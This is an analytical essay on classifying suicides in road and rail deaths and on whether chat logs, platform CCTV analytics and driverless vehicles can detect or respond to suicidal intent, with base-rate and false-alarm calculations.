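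The Swedish study is better evidence on this last point because it followed individual deaths from one category to another, while Schmeckenbecher and colleagues could only compare national rates. Those suicide and accident rates tended to rise and fall together. If deaths were only moving between the two categories, one rate should rise as the other fell. Something that affects both, such as heavy drinking, could also explain the pattern. But their warning about accidents deserves attention, because the Finnish investigators found suicides among deaths first classed as unintentional, and few countries check such deaths for suicides.

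Psychological autopsies, which reconstruct a dead person's life from interviews and records, could help find suicides that the authorities missed. The Federal Railroad Administration published results from 55 such autopsies in 2013. All 55 concerned deaths already identified as suicides, so the results could show what those people had in common but not how many other suicides the authorities had missed.

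### Train surfing

Train surfing means riding on the outside of a moving train, which can be fatal. People usually do it for the thrill or to impress others. They deliberately accept the danger but expect to survive, so the act alone is a poor guide to whether a rider meant to die.

The Chief Coroner notes that coroners sometimes use "misadventure" when a deliberate act unexpectedly and unintentionally goes wrong, and official statistics count such deaths with accidents. The Ovenstone criteria handle such deaths less well. A teenager who had been depressed for months and died while train surfing with friends would meet one of the six British signs, although his friends' presence and a plan to meet again the next day would suggest he meant to live.

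Some riders may not care whether they survive. The Indian Health Service defines a death as suicide if the person had any intent to die, whereas an English coroner asks whether the person probably intended to die. The death of a rider with mixed feelings could therefore be classed as suicide under the first definition but receive an open conclusion in England, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

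An automated system would face the same difficulty. If it detected someone on the outside of a train, the immediate response would be to stop the train safely, whatever the person's reason for being there. Afterwards, somebody would have to talk to the rider, because treating every rider as suicidal would send crisis workers to many thrill-seekers, while treating them all as trespassers would punish some people who needed care.

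### Sensor logs and chat logs

A driverless car's log can help establish what happened. It may show where a pedestrian was, how fast they moved and when the car braked, which could reveal that the person tripped or that the car reacted late. But this evidence is mostly about the act. The Swedish experts also had detailed evidence about the crash, the vehicle and the road, but still could not classify 20 deaths. Continuous video might have resolved some of those cases, but it would not have recorded a recent bereavement or a previous attempt.

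Chat logs are more promising because they can contain evidence about the person's life and wishes. A clear farewell typed to a chatbot could count as a direct factor under TIDE, and perhaps as the "equivalent proof" of intent that Sweden's highest grade requires. Dated messages could also show whether the person was making plans for the following week. An American investigator might learn from a chat log about earlier attempts that health privacy law keeps out of the railway's files. People who put privacy first could fairly object that using the log this way defeats the purpose of the law, and that the person who has died cannot be asked.

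Investigators would still need to establish who typed the words and whether they belonged to a story, a joke or a song. They would also need to know how long before the death the person wrote them, since suicidal feelings can pass. A log without any mention of suicide proves little, because many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody. TIDE likewise gives no weight to the absence of a note.

How much a message adds depends on how often people who die by accident have written something similar:

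odds of suicide after finding the message = odds before × (share of suicides with such a message ÷ share of accidents with one)

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people who die by suicide and 10% of people who die in accidents have recently told a chatbot that they feel hopeless. If a death seemed equally likely to be suicide or an accident before such a message was found, the message raises the odds of suicide from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. That meets the balance-of-probabilities standard but leaves considerable reasonable doubt. If 30% of accident victims had sent similar messages, instead of 10%, the probability would be only 57%.

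Investigators rarely know how often people who die in accidents had sad conversations beforehand, because they have little reason to search the messages of someone who seems to have died in an ordinary crash. Without that comparison, they can easily read too much into a sad conversation.

By the same calculation, evidence that helps an inquest may not justify raising an alarm about a living person. If one user in 10,000 were about to attempt suicide, a message that multiplied the odds by four would put its sender's risk at only about four in 10,000.

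### Labels for training detectors

A developer who trains a detector on past incidents needs a label for each one, such as "suicide" or "accident". In the Swedish data, a perfect detector would flag exactly the 36 people whom the experts finally classed as suicides. If its developer checked it against the labels based on crash evidence alone, it would appear to have raised 14 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would seem to be 61% instead of 100%, assuming that the 22 original suicides were all among the 36. A developer who adjusted the detector to remove these apparent errors would make it worse.

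Undetermined deaths are also hard to label. Counting them as suicides works well for a national total, where errors about individuals matter less. In the detector's training data, though, this would label eight unresolved Swedish deaths as suicides when nobody could tell whether they were. Leaving such deaths out avoids this, but then the developer tests the detector only on the clearer cases, and it will probably look more accurate than it would be in use. A better option is to keep a separate "undetermined" label and report how the results change under different assumptions about those deaths.

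Some labels are also circular. If investigators class a death as suicide because of how the person behaved on a platform, a camera system trained on that label will learn the investigators' idea of suicidal behaviour, whether or not it is right. Marks made a similar complaint about Facebook, whose software learned from its reviewers' decisions. Labels that rest on a note or a survivor's own account avoid this problem, although people who leave notes or agree to talk may differ from those who don't.

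### Liability

A finding of suicide does not settle who is liable for a death. The Chief Coroner tells coroners not to word a conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. Neither "accident" nor "suicide" means that nobody was to blame. One model conclusion in the Chief Coroner's guidance records a suicide and attributes it partly to a failure to recognise the danger and take precautions.

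A chat log could support both a finding that someone intended to die and a claim that the company was warned and failed to act. Several lawsuits against chatbot companies rely on such logs. Even if a log established the user's intent, a court would still have to decide what the company should have done and whether that would have made a difference.

A suspicion of suicide can reduce the scrutiny of a death involving a vehicle. In guidance issued in 2013, the Chief Coroner explained that railway operators in Britain should not report a death under the workplace accident rules if there is any suspicion of suicide, and that the inquest then doesn't normally need a jury. Signs such as earlier attempts or prolonged depression can be enough for suspicion. A coroner can still summon a jury, and the guidance suggests leaning towards doing so if the cause is unclear.

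A similar rule for driverless cars would be risky, because the manufacturer would hold much of the evidence and might prefer a finding of suicide to one of braking failure. A chatbot company might prefer that a death not be ruled a suicide. In both cases, independent investigators should get the original log, including any gaps, instead of the company's summary.

### How to test whether logs are enough

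Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the Swedish comparison with logs. For each death, one panel would see only the sensor and chat logs, another only the psychosocial investigation, and a third everything, with no panel knowing the others' verdicts. If the logs-only panel reached nearly the same verdicts as the panel that saw everything, including in cases that crash evidence could not resolve, logs could replace some of the interviews with relatives. If it reached more verdicts but they often differed from those of the panel that saw everything, the logs would be making investigators more confident but not more accurate.

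The study would have to include randomly chosen apparent accidents, investigated just as thoroughly. This would show how often people who die by accident have written something that looks suicidal, and how many apparent accidents were suicides. Even if 100 such investigations found no suicides, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about eight missed suicides among the 273 deaths classed as certain accidents in the Swedish figures.

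Survivors could provide a better check than any panel, because researchers can ask them what they intended. Some will not want to say and others may not know, but their answers would be independent of the logs.

Testing whether logs could one day replace interviews with families would take more than one country's road deaths from a single year. Psychosocial investigation added 14 suicides to Sweden's count for 2012. If logs alone had identified seven of those, the true identification rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%, so researchers would need to pool several years or several countries. They would also need families' cooperation, because the comparison depends on the interviews.

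## Can cameras detect intent in time, and at what cost in false alarms?

A platform camera records only behaviour, so it can give warning of a suicide attempt only if people behave differently shortly beforehand and few other passengers behave the same way.

The best evidence on both questions comes from the Montreal metro. *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk* (Mishara, Bardon and Dupont, 2016) reported two studies of the metro's security footage. One looked for behaviours that might warn of a suicide attempt, and the other tested whether observers saw the same behaviours in ordinary passengers.

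### The Montreal studies

The metro operator supplied footage of all 66 suicide attempts between 2010 and 2013, from every camera that had captured the person. Six sets of recordings were too poor to use, which left 60 people: 41 men, 18 women and one person whose sex the researchers could not determine. Footage of each incident ran from one hour to more than 20 hours.

Mishara watched a random sample of 14 incidents and listed the behaviours he saw, stopping once further recordings added nothing new. Six doctoral students in psychology volunteered to code the incidents using this list, but two found the footage too disturbing and withdrew. Two students coded each incident independently. After training, the four who remained agreed completely on the listed behaviours.

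Fifty of the 60 people (83%) showed at least one behaviour that needed no interpretation, such as where they stood, how they moved or what they did with their belongings, and 37 showed two or more. Forty-five people (75%) showed at least one behaviour that required judgement, such as seeming anxious, intoxicated or "strange".

Forty-five people also showed possible signs of ambivalence, such as hesitating or trying to turn back, which suggests that approaching them early might often have helped. But there was little time to do so, since 36 of the attempts came within 15 minutes of the person entering the station, 31 of them within ten.

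The students knew that every recording contained an attempt, so they may have read meaning into ordinary movements. To address this, the second study used 63 five-minute recordings, each from a single camera and ending before the attempt began. The researchers mixed these at random with 56 recordings from the same cameras, at the same time of day and on the same day of the week, when no attempt followed. Thirty-three undergraduates received ten minutes of instruction and then watched the recordings without rewinding. They were asked to tick any of 13 behaviours they saw in anyone on the screen, but not to judge who was suicidal.

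In 30 of the 63 recordings made before an attempt, the undergraduates saw none of the 13 behaviours. Two behaviours, one involving the person's belongings and the other a repeated pattern of movement, appeared only before attempts. At least one of them appeared in 15 of the 63 recordings (24%), and neither appeared in the 56 comparison recordings. Mishara and colleagues concluded that these two behaviours could identify 24% of people about to attempt suicide with no false positives.

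### What "no false positives" means

The 24% is rough, because 15 out of 63 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 15% to 36%. The absence of false positives is even less certain. When something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of never seeing it. For 56 ordinary recordings, that limit is 5.4%, so as many as one in 19 could contain a false positive even though the study found none.

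This limit is per recording, and one recording can show several passengers. Even if each recording had shown ten different people, 560 in all, the limit would be about 0.5% of passengers, or thousands of people a day on a busy metro.

The result may also overstate how well the two cues work. The researchers picked them from 13 candidates after finding that neither appeared in the comparison recordings. With that many candidates, one or two might have been absent by chance. A fairer test would choose the cues first and then try them on new footage.

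The undergraduates also worked as a panel of 19 to 23 people per session, and a behaviour counted only if at least three of them reported it. The researchers discarded the ratings of four people who saw signs of distress or strangeness in almost every recording. A control room may have one operator watching many screens, with no panel to correct that person's mistakes.

Mishara and colleagues suggested that a combination of two or more of the other behaviours might also indicate risk, but their own data give this limited support. Two or more of the 13 behaviours appeared in 24 of the 63 recordings made before an attempt (38%) and in nine of the 56 others (16%). Such a combination is therefore about 2.4 times as common before an attempt, a difference far too small to pick out one person among thousands.

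Observers also disagreed about who seemed anxious or depressed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.84 for the cue involving belongings and 0.61 for the movement cue, but only 0.08 for "anxious or depressive" behaviour. Different operators told to look for people who seem depressed would therefore pick out different passengers.

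Memory may also exaggerate the cues. Mishara and colleagues cite a survey of 202 German police officers, who reported the belongings cue in 50% of railway suicides. In the Montreal footage, it appeared in 15% of cases in the first study and 8% in the second. The settings differed, but witnesses may also remember a telling detail better than an uneventful wait.

British research also suggests that suicidal intent is hard to recognise from behaviour. In *Developing a framework of behaviours before suicides at railway locations*, Ryan collected 70 examples of reported behaviour from incident records, descriptions of footage, accounts of rescues and workshops with 12 experts. Many of them, such as waiting for a long time, are hard to tell from what other passengers do. The experts listed both erratic and inconspicuous behaviour, and some relied on a "gut feeling" that something was wrong. Ryan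 cites interviews with 20 people who had survived an attempt, most of whom had behaved like everyone else on the platform. Some of the clearest signs came only seconds beforehand, leaving little time for a rescuer to intervene.

### How software turns footage into a risk score

Software could at least watch every screen at once. Older systems raise an alarm when someone crosses a boundary, such as a fence or the edge of the track, and by then an attempt may already have begun. Researchers have therefore tried to train software to recognize cues that come earlier.

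The main obstacle to detecting intent is a shortage of examples. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* (Onie, Li and colleagues, 2021) found only three studies of behaviour before an attempt that might help to predict one. Detection software learns from hand-labelled footage and often needs retraining for each site. In one scene at an Australian coastal site, a standard program detected three of four people, with low confidence. After training on footage from the site, it detected all four with much higher confidence. There is enough ordinary footage for that kind of training, but footage of people in crisis is rare and private.

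The same group staged footage to make up for the shortage. In *Towards Building a Visual Behaviour Analysis Pipeline for Suicide Detection and Prevention* (Li, Onie and colleagues, 2022), a team member performed eight actions, some ordinary and some typical of a crisis. The researchers trained the software on 95 clips, made up of these performances and a few clips of real visitors, then tested it on 15 new simulated clips. It flagged four of the five that portrayed a crisis and one of the ten that did not.

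With so few clips, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The larger problem is that the people in the clips were acting. An actor who has read a list of warning signs will probably show them more clearly than a person in despair, and an actor pretending to be an ordinary visitor is unlikely to reproduce the full range of odd things that visitors do. The test also showed how a small early error can lead to a later one. The software lost track of one person and gave them a second identity, so it missed a repeated pattern of behaviour that was now split between two apparent people.

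The most complete system so far uses real footage. Naimi, Bouachir and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide Risk Assessment from AI-powered Video Surveillance*, published a framework for metro stations in May 2026. It works in seven steps:

1. Detection finds each person in every frame of the video and draws a box around them.
2. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the software follows one person through the scene.
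3. Pose estimation marks the person's joints, reducing them to a moving stick figure.
4. Action recognition labels what the stick figure is doing, such as walking or standing. This step uses a model that Naimi, Bouachir and colleagues introduced in *SSTAR* (2025).
5. Platform mapping divides the platform into zones and converts each person's place in the picture into a position on a flat plan.
6. A heatmap shows where people at risk spent their time in past recordings. The software scores each new passenger by how closely their path matches it.
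7. A risk model combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, which it updates as the person moves about.

The last step can be written as:

risk score = σ(*f*(*x*))

Here *x* is a list of eight measurements of one person over a period of time, covering where the person has been, for how long, and how often they have repeated certain movements. The function *f* adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the measurements. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. An operator can see which measurements raised a score, which makes an alarm easier to check than a bare warning.

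The score measures how much someone's visible behaviour may deserve preventive attention. Naimi and colleagues say that it does not represent suicidal intent. It is not a probability either. About a quarter of the people in the data were at risk, and the training gave them extra weight, so a score of 0.98 does not mean that a passenger on a real platform has a 98% chance of attempting suicide.

### How well the framework performed

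The data covered 66 people at risk and 190 others. The researchers split them into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. A randomly chosen person at risk should score higher than a randomly chosen passenger from the other group about 83% of the time. At the cut-off the researchers chose, sensitivity was 63% and the false-positive rate was 9.8%.

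The framework achieved a sensitivity of 63% rather than 24% by accepting many more false positives. It flagged about one in ten of the people who were not at risk. In one of the two scenes the paper presents as successes, an ordinary passenger scored above the cut-off and would have set off an alarm.

Better computer vision would solve only part of this problem. When the researchers replaced the software's detection, tracking and action labels with correct ones made by hand, sensitivity rose to 87%, but the false-positive rate fell only to 7.1%. Most of the false alarms therefore came from passengers who actually behaved in ways the model associated with risk. A newer model might learn subtler differences between the two groups, but it would need many more real examples.

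The software could do worse on new footage. The number and type of recordings closely match those in the 2016 study, and Mishara worked on both, so the footage appears to be largely the same. If so, the team tested the software on recordings that had helped suggest what it should look for. The researchers also built the heatmap from people at risk in the same data. Unless they rebuilt it for every test, it may have included the paths of the people they were testing. Results also varied widely between the ten groups, since each contained only six or seven people at risk.

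The framework does not yet look for the cue involving belongings, one of the two that best distinguished the groups in 2016. The sensitivity and false-positive rates also don't show how early an alarm would sound. A correct alarm three minutes before a train arrives gives staff time to walk over, but one three seconds before may be useless. Naimi and colleagues have not yet tested the system live, which they describe as an important step towards using it.

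### The base-rate calculation

Suicide attempts are far rarer among passengers than unpaid goods were in the shop security gate example. Suppose a metro carries a million passengers a day and has one suicide attempt a week, and its detector has the 24% sensitivity of the two Montreal cues. Suppose also that the detector's false-positive rate is only 0.1%, well below what the Montreal recordings could establish.

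false alarms a week = 7,000,000 × 0.001 = 7,000

true alarms a week = 1 × 0.24 = 0.24

alarms for each true one = (7,000 + 0.24) ÷ 0.24 ≈ 29,000

The detector would raise no alarm for 99.9% of ordinary passengers, but only about one alarm in 29,000 would be for someone about to attempt suicide. Staff would meet such a person roughly once a month, and three out of four attempts would set off no alarm at all. If the false-positive rate were a hundred times lower, about one alarm in 290 would be correct.

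| Detector | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 framework: 63% sensitivity, 9.8% false positives | 686,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 24% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 7,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 24% sensitivity, 0.001% false positives | 70 | 1 in 290 |

Raising sensitivity helps much less than reducing false positives. A detector that caught every attempt but kept the 0.1% false-positive rate would still raise about 7,000 false alarms for each correct one. The base rate matters as much as the false-positive rate. Montreal had about 15 attempts a year rather than 52. With the same number of passengers, the share of correct alarms in the middle row of the table would fall to about one in 100,000.

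The calculation counts an alarm as false unless the person would have attempted suicide on that journey. Some of the other people flagged may have been thinking about suicide and gone home, and some may have been ill, drunk or frightened and glad of help. The share of alarms that lead staff to somebody in need could therefore be much higher than one in 29,000, though nobody has measured it.

### What a false alarm costs

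Whether one correct alarm in 290 is acceptable depends on what staff do when the alarm sounds. A response does more good than harm overall if:

chance the alarm is right × good done by a correct response > chance it is wrong × harm done by a mistaken one

If one alarm in 290 is real, responding is justified only if a correct response does at least 289 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If one in 29,000 is real, the ratio must be about 29,000.

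A friendly greeting may pass even the second test. The middle detector in the table would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 15 per station in a network the size of Montreal's, which has 68 stations. If each greeting took two minutes, staff would spend about 970 hours on greetings for every person they reached who was about to attempt suicide. That is roughly half a year's work for one employee, which could be worth paying for if greetings often prevented a death. Most passengers greeted by mistake would lose very little by being asked if they needed directions.

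But staff might stop responding promptly. A respondent to the British survey by Joyner and colleagues said that repeated false activations had led to "apathy in response".

If each alarm stopped trains and delayed 500 passengers by two minutes, a thousand false alarms a day would cause almost 17,000 hours of passenger delay, and no metro could run like that. At the lower false-positive rate, there would be ten stops a day and about 170 hours of delay, which an operator might consider. Asking a driver to approach slowly would cause less delay than a full stop and might still give the driver time to react.

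Calling the police would be harder to justify at either rate because it risks detention or violence. Even with the best detector in the table, officers would go to about 290 people for each one who was about to attempt suicide.

Having a person check each alarm could reduce the problems that false alarms cause. Mishara and colleagues suggested that software could prompt somebody to look at a particular screen straight away. Suppose an operator spent 15 seconds on each of the 7,000 weekly alarms, dismissed 99% of the false ones and kept 80% of the true ones. The checking would take about 29 hours a week, and about one in 370 of the remaining alarms would be correct. But observers in Montreal could hardly agree on who seemed anxious or depressed, so an operator may not be able to dismiss 99% of the false alarms without also dismissing people in danger.

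These calculations apply to predictions of what someone might do. Detecting a person already on the track is much easier, because almost nobody should be there and a train should stop whatever the person intends. New York's transit agency, the MTA, plans to test both kinds of detection. Khalifeh (2026), in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*, reports that the agency wants cameras on the front of a train to alert the driver to people or objects on the track. The same system could also follow erratic movement at platform edges. Detecting a person or object on the track could justify braking immediately, but detecting erratic movement would need a far lower false-positive rate to justify the same response.

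### Who the false alarms fall on

False alarms would fall disproportionately on passengers who are ill or drunk. The undergraduates noticed target behaviours in ten of the 56 Montreal comparison recordings, and two of those ten involved people who seemed intoxicated. The researchers' category of "strange" behaviour consisted of things that looked like symptoms of a mental health problem or intoxication, so a detector built on it would flag many ill or drunk people whether or not they wanted to die.

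The 2026 framework avoids judging appearance, but movement can also reveal who somebody is. An autistic passenger might pace to stay calm in a noisy station. Someone with a movement disorder may walk in a way that the software has little data on, and a homeless man may spend hours on a platform because it is warm. A woman having a panic attack might repeatedly approach a train and back away. These people could set off the detector day after day without doing anything wrong.

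An average false-positive rate can hide how unevenly false alarms are spread among passengers. Suppose that 1% of passengers falsely set off the detector on 5% of their journeys, and everyone else on 0.05%. The overall rate would still be about 0.1%, but that 1% would account for about half of all false alarms. A commuter in that group who made 230 journeys a year would set off 11 or 12 false alarms a year. Other commuters who travelled as often would go almost nine years, on average, between false alarms.

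Nobody knows whether the framework has such a bias. Naimi and colleagues had too little data, and their recordings were too poor, to compare results by sex or age. They acknowledge that computer vision can work less well for some groups than others. The framework could also miss more cases in some groups than in others. The first Montreal study included only 18 women, far too few to show whether the cues work as well for women as for men.

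The harm of a false alarm also depends on the response. If an alarm prompts staff to greet a homeless man kindly every morning, he may not mind, and may even be glad of it. If it leads guards to move him on, he loses his shelter because software misclassified his waiting as dangerous. Joyner and colleagues mention a similar worry that watchlists could exclude people with mental health problems from public places.

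The purpose of the cameras can also change. Berlin's police installed about 30 new cameras at a metro station in August 2026 to test software that looks for "suspicious" behaviour. Residents, politicians and digital rights experts doubt that the software works, according to The Village Україна's *У Берліні тестують ШІ-камери для відстеження «підозрілої» поведінки перехожих* (2026). One system could flag a person who lingers on a platform as suicidal, while another could flag the same person as a criminal, and the responses would be very different. An operator that installs cameras for suicide prevention should therefore rule out other uses of the alarms from the start.

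### A field trial

The false-positive rate would be easy to measure. By the 3/*n* rule, 300,000 ordinary passengers without a single false alarm would show that the rate is probably below 0.001%, and a metro with a million passengers a day carries that many in a few hours. Researchers could run a finished version of the software on several weeks of stored footage from a city that wasn't used in its training. Using stored footage would also avoid the ethical problem of leaving live alarms unanswered.

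The same test should include every known attempt from the period for which footage survives, and record how long before each one the alarm sounded. Sensitivity would take longer to establish, because attempts are rare. With 100 attempts, a sensitivity estimate of 24% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Montreal would need almost seven years to record that many attempts, so several cities would have to pool their footage.

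Stored footage rarely shows who is disabled or homeless, so to test for bias, researchers could pay volunteers from these groups to make ordinary journeys past the cameras, then compare how often the software flags them with how often it flags other passengers. The volunteers could also advise on which responses they would find helpful or humiliating.

If the software did well enough, a live trial could introduce it at different stations in random order. Some stations should get extra staff but no alarms, because a friendly employee on the platform might prevent suicides without the software. Staff could invite the people they approached to a confidential conversation afterwards, to find out how many apparent false alarms involved someone thinking about suicide. The researchers should count suicide attempts across the network and nearby, in case people went elsewhere.

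Proving that the alarms save lives would be much harder. If the detector caught 24% of attempts and staff prevented half of those, attempts would fall by 12%. A trial comparing two equal groups of stations would need about 1,900 attempts to have a good chance of detecting a fall that small. A metro with one attempt a week would take 37 years to record that many, while 20 such metros together would take about two.

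New York's project could supply some of the missing figures much sooner. The MTA expects to spend $5 million to $10 million on the test. It will then remove the equipment and decide whether the technology could work across the system. For that decision, it would need to count the alarms per million passengers, how many alarms led staff to somebody who needed help, and how many people in danger the cameras missed.

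## What driverless vehicles can infer and do

A driverless car has even less time than a platform camera to work out what a person intends. It controls the danger, though, so it can slow down or stop without waiting for anyone to answer an alarm. To do that, its software has to predict where the person will go, but it seldom has to infer the reason.

### From detection to action

The software first detects people in the data from the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners. It then tracks each person to work out their speed and direction, and predicts where they could be over the next few seconds. Finally, it chooses an action, such as carrying on, slowing or stopping. It repeats this cycle many times a second, so it can soon correct a wrong prediction.

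The part of the prediction step that researchers call "intention recognition" covers only the intention to cross the road. In *Research on a Pedestrian Crossing Intention Recognition Model*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) used 1,980 crossings they recorded at a zebra crossing without traffic lights. They gave their model seven inputs: the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance of each from the crossing, the time left before a collision, and the pedestrian's age and gender. The model was a neural network that carries information forward from one moment to the next and gives more weight to the most informative moments.

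The model recognised whether someone would cross with 96% accuracy at the moment of crossing and 91% accuracy 0.6 seconds earlier, or about one error in 11. Wrongly predicting that a person will wait is much more serious than wrongly predicting that they will cross, because the car may keep going instead of slowing down unnecessarily.

Nearly everyone in recordings like these is trying to cross the road safely. A model trained on them may learn to predict that pedestrians will keep out of a car's way, and may therefore wrongly predict the movements of someone who isn't trying to, including someone who is drunk, a person with dementia or a small child. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes how a two-year-old fell on a crossing in front of a Waymo, which stopped. Her father said the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would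 not have hit her. No model of the child's intentions could have predicted the fall, because she did not intend it.

Developers can add simulated examples of rare behaviour to the training data, though these may not resemble what people in a crisis do. A simpler safeguard is for the software to always assume some minimum risk that a person near the road will enter it. Tracking also helps, because a person's movement towards the car's path should quickly outweigh an earlier prediction that they would wait.

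### The braking rule

Suppose that *p* is the chance of a collision if the car does not brake, *H* is the harm a collision would do, and *C* is the cost of braking needlessly. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the better choice when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the rule becomes:

brake if *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 10,000, the car should brake when the probability of a collision is at least 1 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0001. It should do so even if 9,999 out of 10,000 such stops are unnecessary. These figures are illustrative, not any manufacturer's settings.

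The person's motive can raise *p*, because somebody who wants to be hit is more likely to enter the car's path, but it is not a term in the rule and does not change the duty to avoid the collision. Even if a wish to die made *H* 100 times smaller, the car should still brake whenever the chance of a collision was above 1%, and for a person standing in its path the chance is close to 100%.

Intent could matter slightly earlier, while the person is still on the pavement. Suppose that one pedestrian in ten million is about to step in front of a passing car deliberately, and that the software can recognise a cue that appears in 24% of these people, as the two Montreal cues did, but in only 0.1% of other pedestrians. The cue would be 240 times as common among people about to step out deliberately as among everyone else. Detecting it would raise the probability that a pedestrian is about to do so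 from one in ten million to about one in 42,000.

That probability is below 0.0001, so the cue alone would not justify a full stop. But slowing down a little has a smaller downside. If that downside is 0.1 units and slowing would prevent half the harm, the threshold for slowing is 0.1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00002, and the probability is just above it. A good detector of suicidal intent might therefore make a car slightly more cautious. Once the person steps off the kerb, the movement is a far stronger reason to brake.

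Needless braking can do damage. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely. If this danger made the average needless stop ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise to 0.001, which still favours braking in most doubtful cases.

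Sometimes braking cannot prevent a collision, and philosophers have asked whether the car should swerve and hit someone or something else instead. In *Ethical Suicide Prevention in an Artificial Intelligence Driven Society*, Orr, van Kessel and Parry (2023) ask whom a car should save if its driver is trying to die and averting the danger might harm others.

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a car facing an unavoidable collision should brake in a straight line. A sharp swerve risks losing control, and the car rarely knows enough about its surroundings to be sure that the risk is worthwhile. On this view, the software does not have to weigh a suicidal pedestrian's life against a careful one's. Davnall limits the argument to single-vehicle cases, but braking in a straight line is still a good default for most of the cases considered here,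 because a car that tried to work out who deserved protection would be guessing about strangers.

### After the car has stopped

Whether someone entered the road on purpose matters more after the car has stopped than before. If a child tripped, the car can usually drive on once the child is safe. A person in a suicidal crisis may need somebody to talk to and may return to the road.

Even then, a person's intent can be hard to judge. The pedestrian who ran towards a Waymo test car in Arizona in 2022 then jumped onto its bonnet and broke the windscreen with their body, according to the crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut. In a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Waymo described a cyclist who touched one of its stationary cars in San Francisco in 2024, dropped the bicycle and fell to the ground. The cyclist might have lost their balance, felt ill or been angry with the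 car.

Neither incident is a confirmed suicide attempt, but this is weak evidence about how often such attempts happen. These reports describe movements and damage rather than motives, and a car that stops in time may not produce a crash report.

According to the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, remote staff can view the scene through the car's cameras and play messages through its external speakers. One message asks people to move back so that the car can leave, and another warns, "Stop. Authorities are on their way." These messages may suit a vandal or a crowd, but the second could frighten someone in despair. The strangers whom Owens and colleagues studied usually began by asking whether the person was OK.

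The plan's sections on rider support and adverse events do not mention suicide or self-harm. Waymo may train its staff for such cases separately, but the public and the regulator cannot judge a procedure it has not published.

A reasonable procedure would keep the car still while a person is in front of it and connect them to a trained employee. The employee could ask whether the person is all right and call the emergency services if the danger continues. Sending police every time would be excessive, since most people who step in front of a driverless car probably want to cross the road.

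Remote staff already handle part of the response to a collision. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child reported minor injuries.

### Driverless trains

A train cannot steer around anyone, and its steel wheels grip steel rails much less than tyres grip a road. With or without a driver, a train often cannot stop in time for a person who appears in front of it. Automating the brakes therefore helps less on a railway than on a road.

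Under the braking rule, early detection justifies braking at a lower probability of collision. If braking would prevent only a share *s* of the harm, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*). By the time a camera on the front of a train detects a person, *s* may already be small. A sensor on the platform or beside the track can raise the alarm before the train is close, when braking would prevent more of the harm.

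International standards for automated metros reflect this difference. Staff watch the track when a driver is in charge at the front of the train, but without a driver the system has to guard against collisions with people. Operators usually either close off the platform edge with screen doors or install track intrusion detection, which uses sensors to detect people who enter the track and stops approaching trains.

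Platform doors and track sensors both work without determining a person's intent. Doors are better where operators can afford them, because a sensor can only react once somebody is on the track. Sensors are more useful where the platform must stay open, but they also respond to some harmless objects.

When the evidence is uncertain, the control room of a driverless line could slow every train approaching a station while an employee checks the platform, much as a signaller can caution drivers on an ordinary railway. Operators still need enough staff at stations or nearby, because a driverless train may have nobody on board to go to the person or reassure passengers.

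On long stretches of open railway, sensors along the whole route would be expensive to install and maintain, so a driverless train would depend mostly on fences and on sensors where people most often get onto the track.

### Passengers who seek harm

A passenger in a driverless car may also want to come to harm. Susskind's passenger asks the car to carry out a wish to die, but a Waymo rider could not give that order. Riders can change the destination, add a stop, call for support or ask the car to pull over. According to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo cannot let passengers command the car directly because they could order it to do something illegal.

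Driverless cars that never hand over control could save lives if they replaced many ordinary cars. In *Road vehicle collision suicide in Australia*, Law, Too and colleagues (2024) examined coroners' records of 640 people who died by suicide in road collisions between 2001 and 2017. Of these, 61% were drivers and 39% were pedestrians. Orr and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars may reduce suicides by crash. Denying drivers control would be a form of means restriction, although some might turn to another method.

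The benefit is smaller if a private car's owner can switch to manual driving at any time. Manufacturers could keep automatic emergency braking active in manual mode, which would also protect drivers who are asleep, ill or distracted. In its plan, Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or other controls, but its staff can authorise police officers to drive the car manually. This lets emergency responders move the car without giving every passenger the same power.

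Keeping the doors closed while the car is moving protects every rider, whatever the rider intends, and restricts them only until the car stops. Waymo chooses a stopping place by considering traffic law, free kerb space, the type of road and other people nearby. But a deserted place that meets those conditions could be unsuitable for a rider in crisis. A remote employee could suggest continuing to a hospital or a friend's home, but if the rider refused, driving on would soon amount to detention.

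Riders can reach Waymo's support staff at any hour, and the company says staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. The car has two-way audio, which respondents to the survey by Joyner and colleagues rated highly. Staff can also start the conversation. When a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to hospital, staff noticed "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site.

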